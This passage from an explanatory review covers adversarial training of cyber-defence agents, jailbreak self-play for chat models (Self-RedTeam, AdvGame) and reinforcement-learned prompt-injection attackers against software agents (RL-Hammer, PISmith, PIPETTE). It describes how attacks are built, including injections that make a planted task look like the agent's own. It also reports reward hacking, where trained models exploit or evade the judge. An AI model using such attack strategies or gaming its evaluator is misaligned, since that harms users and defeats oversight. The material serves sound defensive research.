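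If the oracles are exact and the number of strategies is finite, the algorithm always reaches an equilibrium of the full game. For a network, finding an exact best response is intractable, so researchers train an approximate one by reinforcement learning. *CyGym* (2025) describes this generalisation, policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper discussed earlier. Even approximating a best response is difficult when a defender can act on any set of devices at once, since 20 devices have over a million possible subsets.

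The algorithm also provides a measure of how vulnerable the defender remains. Let $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_A$ be the two sides' current mixtures, $\hat\pi_A$ a new attacker trained against $\sigma_D$, and $u_A$ the attacker's average payoff. The estimated exploitability is

$$u_A(\sigma_D,\hat\pi_A)-u_A(\sigma_D,\sigma_A),$$

the amount an attacker gains by switching to the new strategy. Miles (2024), in *AI vs. AI*, a poster by one of Palmer's co-authors, gives figures for a framework of this kind developed by BAE Systems, a defence company. In the second CAGE challenge, exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50. In PrimAITE, another simulator, it fell from 0.019 to 0.004.

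Miles interprets a value of zero or less as a sign that the attacker could not find a best response, which is a good result but doesn't show that none exists. True exploitability can't be negative, because an attacker can always keep its current mixture and lose nothing. A value of −12.50 means the newly trained attacker did worse than the attackers already on the list, so its training missed strategies at least as good as theirs. The defender may have become hard to attack, or the new attacker may have got stuck in training, as several of the Go adversaries did.

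Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee a good defence. If the defender always guards door 1 and the attacker always uses door 2, the attacker gains nothing by switching doors, so exploitability is zero. Yet the defender loses 1 point every time and could reduce this loss to 0.75. Evaluators therefore need to consider the defender's actual losses as well as exploitability.

Each repetition of the loop requires training a new policy for each side and playing it against the opponent's whole list, which Palmer and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. They speed up learning by adding a bonus for reaching more promising states. The standard bonus for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where Φ scores how promising a state is and γ is the discount on future rewards. The bonuses cancel over a sequence of moves in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. Palmer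 and colleagues also let several learning methods supply best responses, which should make the result depend less on any one method's weaknesses.

### Training against a pool of scripts

In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) adapted policy-space response oracles to a much simpler game. Two players compete for control of one resource, such as a server or a password. A player gains 1 point for each turn in control, loses 2 points for seizing the resource and loses 1 for checking who has it. A player finds out when the other has seized the resource only by checking or making its own move.

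Cadet and colleagues trained their main defender against five scripted attackers, concentrating on those that kept control of the resource for longest. They then tested it against seven new attackers, which were versions of the training scripts with different timing. It earned an average of 32.3 points, about the same as in training. A defender that had trained against the five scripts one after another earned 14.2, down from 23.2 in training.

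This is good evidence that training against a mix of opponents works better than training against them in sequence. The size of the advantage is less certain, because it depends on how the method defines success. The best version counted a game as won if the defender controlled the resource at least half the time. When Cadet and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%, the average against new attackers fell to 20.1.

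The unseen attackers also closely resembled the training scripts, and none used a learned strategy. In a separate experiment, Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the learned player to the pool of opponents. The player then performed worse against the scripts. When two learned players faced each other, they reached a stalemate in which each checked often and retook the resource whenever it lost control. Cadet and colleagues suspect that self-play would be more useful in a game with more possible actions.

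A developer who has to add attackers one at a time can at least try to keep the defender from forgetting earlier ones. In *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Sylvester and de Lemos (2025) train the defender on a new attacker while penalising it for departing from its old policy. The defender doesn't need to play the old attacker again. On the second CAGE challenge, this improved performance by 22% over ordinary training when the defender learned two attackers in sequence. The defender had trained on both attackers, so the experiment tested its memory rather than its robustness to unfamiliar attackers.

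### New attackers against finished defenders

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test. They froze four learned defenders from the fourth CAGE challenge, which has a larger network and a team of blue agents, and trained a new adversary against each.

Masukawa and colleagues' attacker is a language model that writes a plan for the whole game. A second model turns the plan into a program that attacks the defender in the simulator. The first model earns a reward for events such as gaining administrator rights or disrupting a service, and loses points for failed actions. It then reads a summary of earlier games and writes a new plan. For comparison, they also trained conventional reinforcement-learning attackers, which choose one action at a time, and tested the language model before any training.

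| Defender's average loss | Stock script | Conventional learned attacker | Untrained language model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | 202 | 311 | 499 | 2,084 |
| H-MARL, expert rules | 133 | 272 | 598 | 850 |
| H-MARL, learned coordinator | 941 | 315 | 1,701 | 2,242 |
| Independent agents | 171 | 262 | 436 | 1,717 |

H-MARL is a defender that divides its work into smaller tasks and coordinates them with either expert rules or a learned policy. On average, the trained language model increased the four defenders' losses by 628% compared with the stock script, and the conventional attacker increased them by 36%. Against one defender, the conventional attacker did less damage than the stock script, even though it had trained against that defender. A developer who used only the conventional attacker would have thought these defenders fairly robust. But the ranking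 of attackers depends on the simulator. In another simulator, CyberWheel, the conventional attacker did slightly more damage than the trained language model, and both cut the defender's reward by almost 100% or more.

Much of the damage did not require learning. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, made a stronger attacker by changing the stock script's probabilities by hand. Against this attacker, the version of H-MARL that uses expert rules lost 843 points, almost exactly as many as it lost to the trained language model. KEEP, a graph-based defender, lost 1,116, about six times its usual loss. The altered attacker gains control of machines faster, usually returns to those it already controls, and spends more of its time on the two actions that directly reduce the defender's score.

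Such an attacker would do more harm to almost any defender, so the percentages reflect the attacker's strength as well as how badly the defenders adapted to something new. Testing simple rule-based defenders against the same attackers would help separate the two effects, but the main comparison by Masukawa and colleagues includes only learned defenders.

Masukawa and colleagues explain that developers had trained and tested defenders like these almost entirely against fixed scripts, so these results do not show that training against learned attackers fails. They propose using their attackers to train stronger defenders but leave that to future work. The decisive experiment would be to train a defender against these attackers and then train another attacker against it, as Tseng and colleagues did in Go.

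### A new layout is a different problem

A defender can also fail because the network has changed, even if the attacker hasn't. Wolk and colleagues tested this by swapping the names and operating systems of two servers while keeping the attackers' scripts the same. The total loss of their best defender, which combined 37 models by vote, rose from 57 to 172. Adding new routes between machines raised it only to 71.

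The defenders were vulnerable to the exchange because each part of their input always described one particular machine. They had learned facts about individual computers, including which decoys to put on them, and the exchange made those facts untrue. The restore-only rule used no such facts, and its score changed by only a few per cent.

More varied training can help here too. Miles describes defenders trained on networks designed by the language model GPT-4. These defenders performed better on unfamiliar networks as the number of training networks grew towards 80. Another approach is to design a defender whose input does not depend on a fixed list of machines. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) develops extensions of this kind for networks that change in shape or size. Neither approach by itself prepares a defender for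 a new kind of attack.

Learned attackers also have trouble with unfamiliar networks. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, trained attackers on five versions of a network that differed only in their addresses, then tested them on a sixth. Some methods transferred partly but did much worse, while language models that had not trained on the network succeeded most often. A defender that beats a learned attacker on a new network may therefore have won only because the attacker did not know the network. A fair test would train a new attacker on that network.

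### From the simulator to a real network

Simulated attackers choose from a short list of actions. The attacker has five in YAWNING TITAN and three in the game in *PoolFlip*. A real intruder might trick an administrator into handing over a password, or tamper with the sensors that supply the defender's alerts. A defender trained in these games never encounters such attacks during training.

Simulators can also reward the wrong behaviour. In the fourth CAGE challenge, an agent that is still carrying out one command ignores any new one without reporting an error. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator still deducts a point if the ignored command was to restore a machine. When they switched off the part of KEEP that waits for an agent to finish, its average loss rose by about 100 points, almost entirely because of this penalty. They also found that rerunning the same defender on the same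 100 games could change its average score by up to 14.9 points, because the defender chooses its actions partly at random. The top two entries on the leaderboard were 4.65 points apart. This noise is far too small to explain a sixfold loss, but it could easily hide a modest gain in robustness or make one appear where there is none.

Training on real machines would avoid some of these problems but is very slow. Wolk and colleagues cite a small virtual network on which one game took 20 to 30 minutes, so a million games played one after another would take at least 38 years. Miles's poster describes a compromise: agents train in a simulator built to match a network of virtual machines, then move to that network. Training this way was over 1,000 times faster than on a real system, and the first transfer succeeded, though the poster doesn't report how well the transferred agents defended the network.

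Some attackers already have far more freedom than these scripts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders. Rice and colleagues know of no production network that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to respond to attacks.

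## Chat models: attacker and defender trained together against jailbreaks

Network defenders trained by reinforcement learning have mostly been used in simulators, but chat models are in public use, and any user can try to jailbreak them. Developers therefore need to find the attacks that a model's safety training has missed.

One approach is to train a second language model to write jailbreaks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 used reinforcement learning to train one model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward. To get more varied attacks, Beutel and colleagues (*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) gave the attacker many goals, each with its own criteria for success, and added a reward for diversity.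 The defender stayed fixed in both the 2022 and 2024 work.

*MART* (2023) trained an attacker and a target model over several rounds, using fine-tuning on selected examples rather than reinforcement learning. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts for the current target, which then learned to resist them. The target's rate of safety violations fell by 84.7% according to an automatic reward model, but by only 53.7% according to human evaluators.

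Two methods published in 2025, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, use reinforcement learning to train both sides at once.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe a round of training that works like this:

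1. The model receives a plain request and instructions to act as the attacker. It rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to make it look dangerous.
2. The same model, now with the defender's instructions, sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
3. A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
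4. Reinforcement learning updates the model's single set of weights using both players' rewards.

Half the requests are harmless, because otherwise the defender could win every round by refusing. The defender gains or loses an amount *h* depending on whether its answer is harmless, and an amount *r* depending on whether it was right to refuse:

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
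| Harmful | Refusal | *h* + *r* |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | *h* − *r* |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −*h* − *r* |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | *h* + *r* |
| Harmless | Refusal | *h* − *r* |

The attacker receives the negative of this reward. It also earns a bonus if its rewritten request stays in the same category as the original, harmful or harmless, which keeps the mix of requests balanced.

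Each player writes out its reasoning before its message, and its opponent sees only the message. Liu and colleagues found that attacks were least diverse when they removed this hidden reasoning. Removing it also changed how often some models refused. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused less often with reasoning than without it. With reasoning, it answered 85% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks, compared with 53% without, but it also gave harmful answers to 14% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 2% without.

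### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the idealised game, an unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a refusal is always safe. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender would answer some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium reward can't be higher than −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which no player can do at an equilibrium.

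The argument is sound, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. "Safe" means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe. The attacker in the proof can send any prompt, while a trained attacker will have explored a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

The guarantee also covers a defender that refuses everything. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a defender can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only requests for which no helpful answer would earn a positive reward, the defender can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's reward below 0. The theorem also holds for an ideal defender that helps whenever it safely can, so a developer couldn't tell from reaching equilibrium which of the two they had.

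The rewards used in training include terms that are missing from the idealised game. Liu and colleagues treat these terms as restrictions that require the attacker to remain able to write harmless requests and forbid the defender from refusing them. They state that the theorem then applies unchanged, but its proof uses an attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt and a defender that refuses everything, and the restrictions rule out both. A similar argument should work with a defender that refuses only harmful requests. The guarantee would then depend on the existence of a defender that can always tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is much of what the training is meant to achieve.

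La Malfa and colleagues also object that the two players share their weights. Every update that improves the defender also changes the attacker, so the model may learn to be consistent with itself instead of finding attacks that challenge the defender. Liu and colleagues did find that safety training affected the attacker. The Llama attacker refused about 25% of requests to write attacks, though attackers built on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, almost never refused. Liu and colleagues reply that the Llama defender still became more robust.

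### Does a learning attacker help?

The next table compares the original models with versions trained in two ways. "Fixed" means reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, and "self-play" means Self-RedTeam. Both methods also included training on examples of ordinary conversation. The first three columns of results give the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer. The last gives the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. Each cell lists the results for the original model, then fixed, then self-play.

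| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6 / 65.5 / 53.9 | 26.5 / 19.3 / 17.8 | 51.7 / 32.8 / 33.0 | 99.2 / 98.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9 | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1 | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2 | 99.2 / 99.2 / 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2 | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4 | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 | 99.2 / 98.8 / 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4 | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4 | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9 | 98.4 / 94.1 / 93.6 |

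Self-play made every model considerably safer, with a few more refusals. Its advantage over fixed prompts is much less consistent. It did better on WildJailbreak for all four models, but the results on HarmBench were mixed, and it did very slightly worse on DAN every time. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests for training. Liu and colleagues' headline claim of an improvement of up to 95% matches a result for plain harmful requests, where Llama's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

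Self-play had a clearer lead over fixed prompts when Liu and colleagues left ordinary conversations out of training. The 7B Qwen model's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 32% with self-play and 59% with fixed prompts. But this version won only 21% of automatic comparisons with GPT-4o on general answers, while the original model won 33%. Adding the conversations restored the win rate but removed about a third of self-play's safety gain.

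It is also unclear how much of self-play's advantage comes from an attacker that keeps learning. The fixed-prompt defender seems to have trained only on plain requests, because requests were rewritten only in runs with an attacker. Rewriting might have helped even if the attacker had not kept learning. The learning defender did change the attacks, however. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used the same tactic 86% of the time, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

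All these test prompts are held-out attacks. Liu and colleagues also used three iterative-adaptive attackers. One of them, PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite a prompt after each failure. Its success rate against the 7B Qwen model fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four of the 50 goals tested. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends a single message per round, which may be why its defender was so much weaker against a longer conversation.

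A defence can achieve a low attack success rate while making the model refuse most harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go programs. It cut Llama's failure rate on HarmBench to 2.3%, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal. The model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 94.8% of them.

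### Two models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) present AdvGame, which trains the attacker and the defender as separate models. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions can't also be a safe defender.

AdvGame also does not use a zero-sum reward. Its defender should respond to a harmful request with a "deflection", meaning safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. That is much easier than a jailbreak, and learning to resist it would not make the defender safer.

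AdvGame therefore gives the attacker a goal of its own. When the request is harmful, the attacker wants the defender to comply. When it is harmless, the attacker wants a deflection. The effect for a harmful request is roughly this:

| Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker, zero-sum | Attacker, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe deflection | Wins | Loses | Loses |
| Gibberish | Loses | Wins | Loses |
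| Harmful help | Loses | Wins | Wins |

In practice, the judge doesn't give scores. It compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, because Paulus and colleagues expected a language model to be more reliable at comparing answers than at grading them. Let $R_w$ be the winning answer's probability under the current defender divided by its probability under the original model, and let $R_l$ be the same ratio for the losing answer. For each pair, the defender minimises the loss

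$$\ln\left(1+(R_l/R_w)^{\beta}\right),$$

where β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the winning answer becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the losing one. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of attacks. A judge first checks that each attack keeps the meaning of the original request, and an attack that changes the meaning can never win.

The underlying objective also penalises both models for moving too far from their original versions. This keeps the attacks readable, so the defender learns to resist attacks in ordinary language but gets little training against nonsense strings that happen to work.

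Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and retested Self-RedTeam alongside it. Each cell gives percentages for the original model, Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, in that order. The first six rows show attack success rates.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 / 16.8 / 4.7 | 25.0 / 14.9 / 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 / 41.1 / 8.5 | 58.6 / 11.5 / 6.4 |
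| DAN | 36.3 / 36.3 / 10.3 | 49.3 / 32.3 / 42.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 / 37.2 / 7.2 | 42.5 / 23.7 / 9.1 |
| GCG | 61.6 / 23.4 / 25.3 | 42.8 / 25.3 / 24.4 |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten tries | 55.6 / 40.9 / 11.3 | 34.4 / 15.9 / 9.7 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100 / 98.4 / 94.4 | 98.8 / 72.8 / 69.9 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 82.4 / 82.8 / 81.2 | 84.4 / 75.6 / 88.0 |

AdvGame was much more robust than Self-RedTeam on most of these tests, and its scores for general knowledge barely changed. Its advantage disappeared against GCG, which uses the model's weights to search for an attack and often produces unreadable text. AdvGame's Llama defender refused 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, compared with 1% for the original model. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which is true of Qwen but not of this Llama result.

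GCG and PAIR are iterative-adaptive attackers that use general methods, so neither was designed around AdvGame's defence. AdvGame's own attacker gets ten attempts and counts as successful if any of them works. It is on the bottom rung of the ladder when it faces the defender it trained with, but it is a held-out attacker for Self-RedTeam, and it succeeded 41% of the time against the Qwen version.

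The two papers disagree about how much Self-RedTeam helps against PAIR. Liu and colleagues found that it cut PAIR's success against the 7B Qwen model by 39%. Paulus and colleagues, using weights supplied by Liu's team, found a reduction of only 17%. Paulus's team may have tested an earlier version or judged the answers differently.

Paulus and colleagues also tested the importance of each part of their method on the Qwen model. These figures are attack success rates, in per cent:

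| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

This is a better test of the learned attacker than Liu and colleagues' comparison, because the attacker in the second row still rewrites requests. Training the attacker cut the success rate on WildJailbreak by about half but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The judge and the moving average mattered much more. The moving average combines the weights from recent training steps, and AdvGame uses these averaged models to write the attacks and answers it trains on. Without the averaging, each side may overfit to its opponent's latest changes.

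The models in both studies are small by current standards. OpenAI has since used self-play at production scale to train GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues note, however, that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks of this kind and on multi-turn attacks.

### When the judge is wrong

In these methods the reward depends on another model's verdict, so reinforcement learning can reward either player for exploiting that model's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who train separate attackers and defenders at Microsoft, found that attackers in longer conversations often wrote the harmful answer themselves instead of getting the defender to write it. Their system now gives the attacker's prompt a score of zero if it is formatted like an answer. It also gives the defender no reward for answering an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which could otherwise be an easy way to evade the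 judge.

Judge errors matter more as the defender improves. Suppose the judge recognises every successful attack but also counts 1% of failed ones as successes. If 10% of attacks really succeed, about 8% of the attacker's rewards are for failed attacks. Once the defender has cut real successes to 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%. The attacker is then mostly learning to fool the judge, and the defender is mostly learning to avoid harmless responses.

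A judge that misses harmful answers is more dangerous than one that flags harmless ones. If the judge overlooks harmful answers written in a certain style, the defender can earn full reward by adopting that style, and its measured safety will rise as it does so.

Training curves may not show that a defence is getting weaker. When Paulus and colleagues switched to a judge that scores one answer at a time, rewards on their validation prompts appeared to improve for both attacker and defender, but the attack success rate on HarmBench tripled. They suspect that the models had learned to exploit the judge, though they don't claim that comparing answers in pairs is always better.

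Testing with a different judge is one safeguard. Liu and colleagues used separate judges for PAIR and X-Teaming, and Self-RedTeam still improved. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* similarly keeps its detectors for new goals out of the attacker's training. Using a different judge catches errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that all the judges share.

Other researchers try to improve the judge. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, using labels set by a majority vote of several experts. *ARES*, from Amazon, looks for attacks that expose faults in both the model and its reward model. It repairs the reward model first, then uses it to retrain the model.

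### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published retests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector to filter text, and two rely on information the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences, and 71% against one of the more resistant filters.

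The three trained defences did no better than the rest. Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench goal against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. StruQ, which targets prompt injection, failed in every case tested, and Meta-SecAlign had a 96% failure rate.

The 12 defences in the study did not include Self-RedTeam or AdvGame, and AdvGame appeared two months later. The trained defences among them had learned from attacks prepared in advance, not from an attacker that kept learning. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers have become meaningfully robust only through training that searches for new attacks as it goes, and only against the kinds of attack covered by that search. Self-play trains this way, so their results don't show that it fails.

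They do show that a good score on fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand a learned attacker. Liu and colleagues had also tested Circuit Breakers on Llama, where it failed on 10.5% of HarmBench's prepared attacks. Self-RedTeam failed on 13.8%, so Circuit Breakers looked like the stronger defence on this test. But a learned attacker beat Circuit Breakers every time on goals from the same benchmark. Self-RedTeam might withstand such an attacker, but its HarmBench score is no reason to expect that it would.

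Nasr and colleagues ask researchers to test defences against attackers who know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. They regard surviving automated attacks as necessary but not sufficient, and warn against making it a training target. They also want human testers to have full details of the defence, and developers to make it easy for outsiders to test their systems by attacking them. Automatic judges can also be fooled, so they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

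### Retests of self-play in 2026

La Malfa and colleagues have since tested Self-RedTeam against their own method, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of extra weights for each role. When each method's attackers faced the other's defenders, their attackers had a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's. Their attackers were also about 15% more successful against the original Qwen model, so at least part of their lead comes from stronger attacks rather than a particular weakness in Self-RedTeam's defenders.

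These attackers had trained against their own partners, as AdvGame's had, so they are held-out attackers. The tournament doesn't show how well a new adversary could do after training against a frozen Self-RedTeam defender. The Go defenders also did well against earlier adversaries before losing to new ones.

Training both sides together may not always keep the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues found that it did, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, GRPO, the attacks became less varied. Two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a defender trained on such a narrow range of attacks may be less robust to unfamiliar ones.

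## Software agents: when a more successful attacker gives a weaker defence

Bullwinkel and colleagues' warning about narrow attackers matters even more for software agents, which can send email, move money and delete files. Any page or message an agent reads may contain a prompt injection. Reinforcement learning has become a standard way to find injections that work, and a developer can then train the agent to resist them. When He and colleagues compared two attackers, the one that succeeded more often in training produced the weaker defender in three of four settings. Their method, PIPETTE, rewards an attacker for finding new kinds of attack as well as for succeeding.

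### Learning from a group of attempts

PIPETTE and both of the attackers in that comparison learn by group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. This is the algorithm outlined earlier, which scores a group of attempts at one goal, such as making the agent transfer money to a stranger, and favours those that beat the group's average. An attempt with reward $r_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, has an *advantage* of

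$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The further the advantage is from zero, the more training changes the attempt's probability.

If one candidate in a group of 16 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so a rare success counts for much more than any one failure. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing. This happens often against a well-defended model. An attacker with a 1-in-1,000 chance per attempt succeeds in only about one of every 63 groups.

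To deal with this problem, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, trained their attacker, RL-Hammer, against an easy target and a well-defended one together. An injection that beats only one of them earns part of the reward, so the attacker can learn on the easy target and sometimes happen to find a method that also works on the hard one. They also dropped GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. RL-Hammer succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 98% of test cases after training against both targets, but never after training against the easy target alone.

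A second problem appears once the attacker starts to succeed. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *PISmith* that an attacker with only a few successes copies them so closely that its attempts become nearly identical and it stops exploring. Their attacker, also called PISmith, therefore earns a bonus for unpredictable wording, which shrinks as its success rate rises. Rare successes also get extra weight in training. Against Meta-SecAlign, PISmith succeeded on 87% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks, compared with 5% for plain GRPO and 9% for PISmith without the bonus.

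A developer who wants training data keeps every successful injection the attacker wrote while it was being trained, whereas measuring a defence requires only the final attacker.

### Twice the successes, no better defence

He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer and PISmith against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The training material was 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of simulated agent work. On Qwen, PISmith compromised 68.75% of the pairs at least once and RL-Hammer 33.39%. On Llama, the rates were close, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer. PISmith also collected more successful injections on both models, with 7,132 on Qwen to RL-Hammer's 4,282.

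The researchers then trained each model on each collection in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised training. In the supervised training, the model learns to take the same actions with the injection present that the original model took without it.

The resulting defenders were tested on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, a separate benchmark that covers office work, team messaging, travel and banking. None of the three test attacks was used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the formatting used to separate different speakers' messages. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are iterative-adaptive. Each makes up to about 250 attempts per pair, and the pair counts as lost if any attempt succeeds. The table gives the attack success rate for whichever attack succeeded most often, with the number of pairs lost in brackets.

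| Defender | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen, supervised | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

The largest difference is eight cases. If the two collections were equally good and the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. The other three differences are one or two cases each, and one of them favours PISmith. Because every defender faced the same 40 pairs, comparing the results pair by pair could give a clearer answer, but the totals don't show which pairs each defender lost.

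The study therefore gives only weak evidence that PISmith's attacks make worse training data. It gives better evidence that compromising twice as many training tasks did not visibly improve the defender. Some of the training may not have helped. The stronger search succeeded on only 7 of these pairs against the undefended Llama model, while the most successful attacks on the two Llama defenders trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 10 and 11. Unless those attacks were ChatInject, the training had made these defenders no safer.

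### New wording, old strategy

He and colleagues suspect mode collapse. An attacker that finds one good trick can use it on hundreds of tasks, but each success gives the defender another example of a weakness it has already learned to fix.

Wen and colleagues had seen this in RL-Hammer, which often settled on a fixed opening and closing that it wrapped around any goal, so one could paste in the two passages without running the attacker. When they rewarded it for using different words, it changed the letter case and the phrasing. When they rewarded differences in meaning, as measured by another model, it put irrelevant questions in front of the same attack. Its measured diversity rose and its success rate stayed at 97% or more, but the underlying strategy hardly changed.

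PISmith's exploration bonus has a similar weakness, because it rewards unpredictable words rather than new strategies. The bonus also shrinks once attacks begin to succeed, which is when the attacker is most likely to repeat itself.

Wen and colleagues also noticed that training runs with different random seeds produced different strategies. One attacker became polite and another commanding. Similarly, the adversaries in Vinitsky and colleagues' robot experiments found different weaknesses because they started from different weights. Pooling the attacks from several RL-Hammer runs would be a simple alternative to PIPETTE and a useful comparison, but He and colleagues report no such test.

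### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE's attacker needs a measure of novelty that doesn't depend on wording, so after each successful attack a language model writes a short explanation of how the injection diverted the agent, leaving out the details of the task. For example, an injection might make the user's request look already finished, or make the planted task look like an item on the agent's own to-do list. A single injection can combine several such strategies.

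A second model turns each explanation into a vector, and an algorithm looks for a small set of basic strategies from which it can rebuild them all. If the columns of $X$ are the explanations, it solves

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1 .$$

The columns of $D$ are the basic strategies, of which He and colleagues use 32, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each strategy goes into each explanation. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many strategies at once, which pushes the algorithm towards strategies that recur. The learned $D$ then serves as a dictionary of known strategies.

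To judge a new attack, the system finds the dictionary entries that best match it and asks a language model how completely they account for the way it works. The answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the attack's explainability $E$. With $s=1$ for a successful attack and $s=0$ for a failure, the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{coverage}}=s\,(1-E).$$

A successful attack earns no extra reward for novelty if the dictionary explains all of it, and 0.75 if the dictionary explains only a quarter of it. Multiplying by $s$ stops the attacker from earning novelty rewards for gibberish.

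The attacker still earns its ordinary reward when it repeats a successful trick, but PIPETTE calculates the advantage for each reward separately within the group. If every attempt in a group succeeds, only the coverage reward distinguishes between them. Every 25 training steps, the system rebuilds the dictionary, adding new strategies and keeping the old ones so that the attacker can't gain by returning to an earlier trick.

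He and colleagues used the same measure to check their diagnosis. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes at successive points in training and measured how well these explained ChatInject's attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and for PISmith it stagnated or fell. For PIPETTE, it reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. However, nobody has checked the model that assigns these scores against human judgement.

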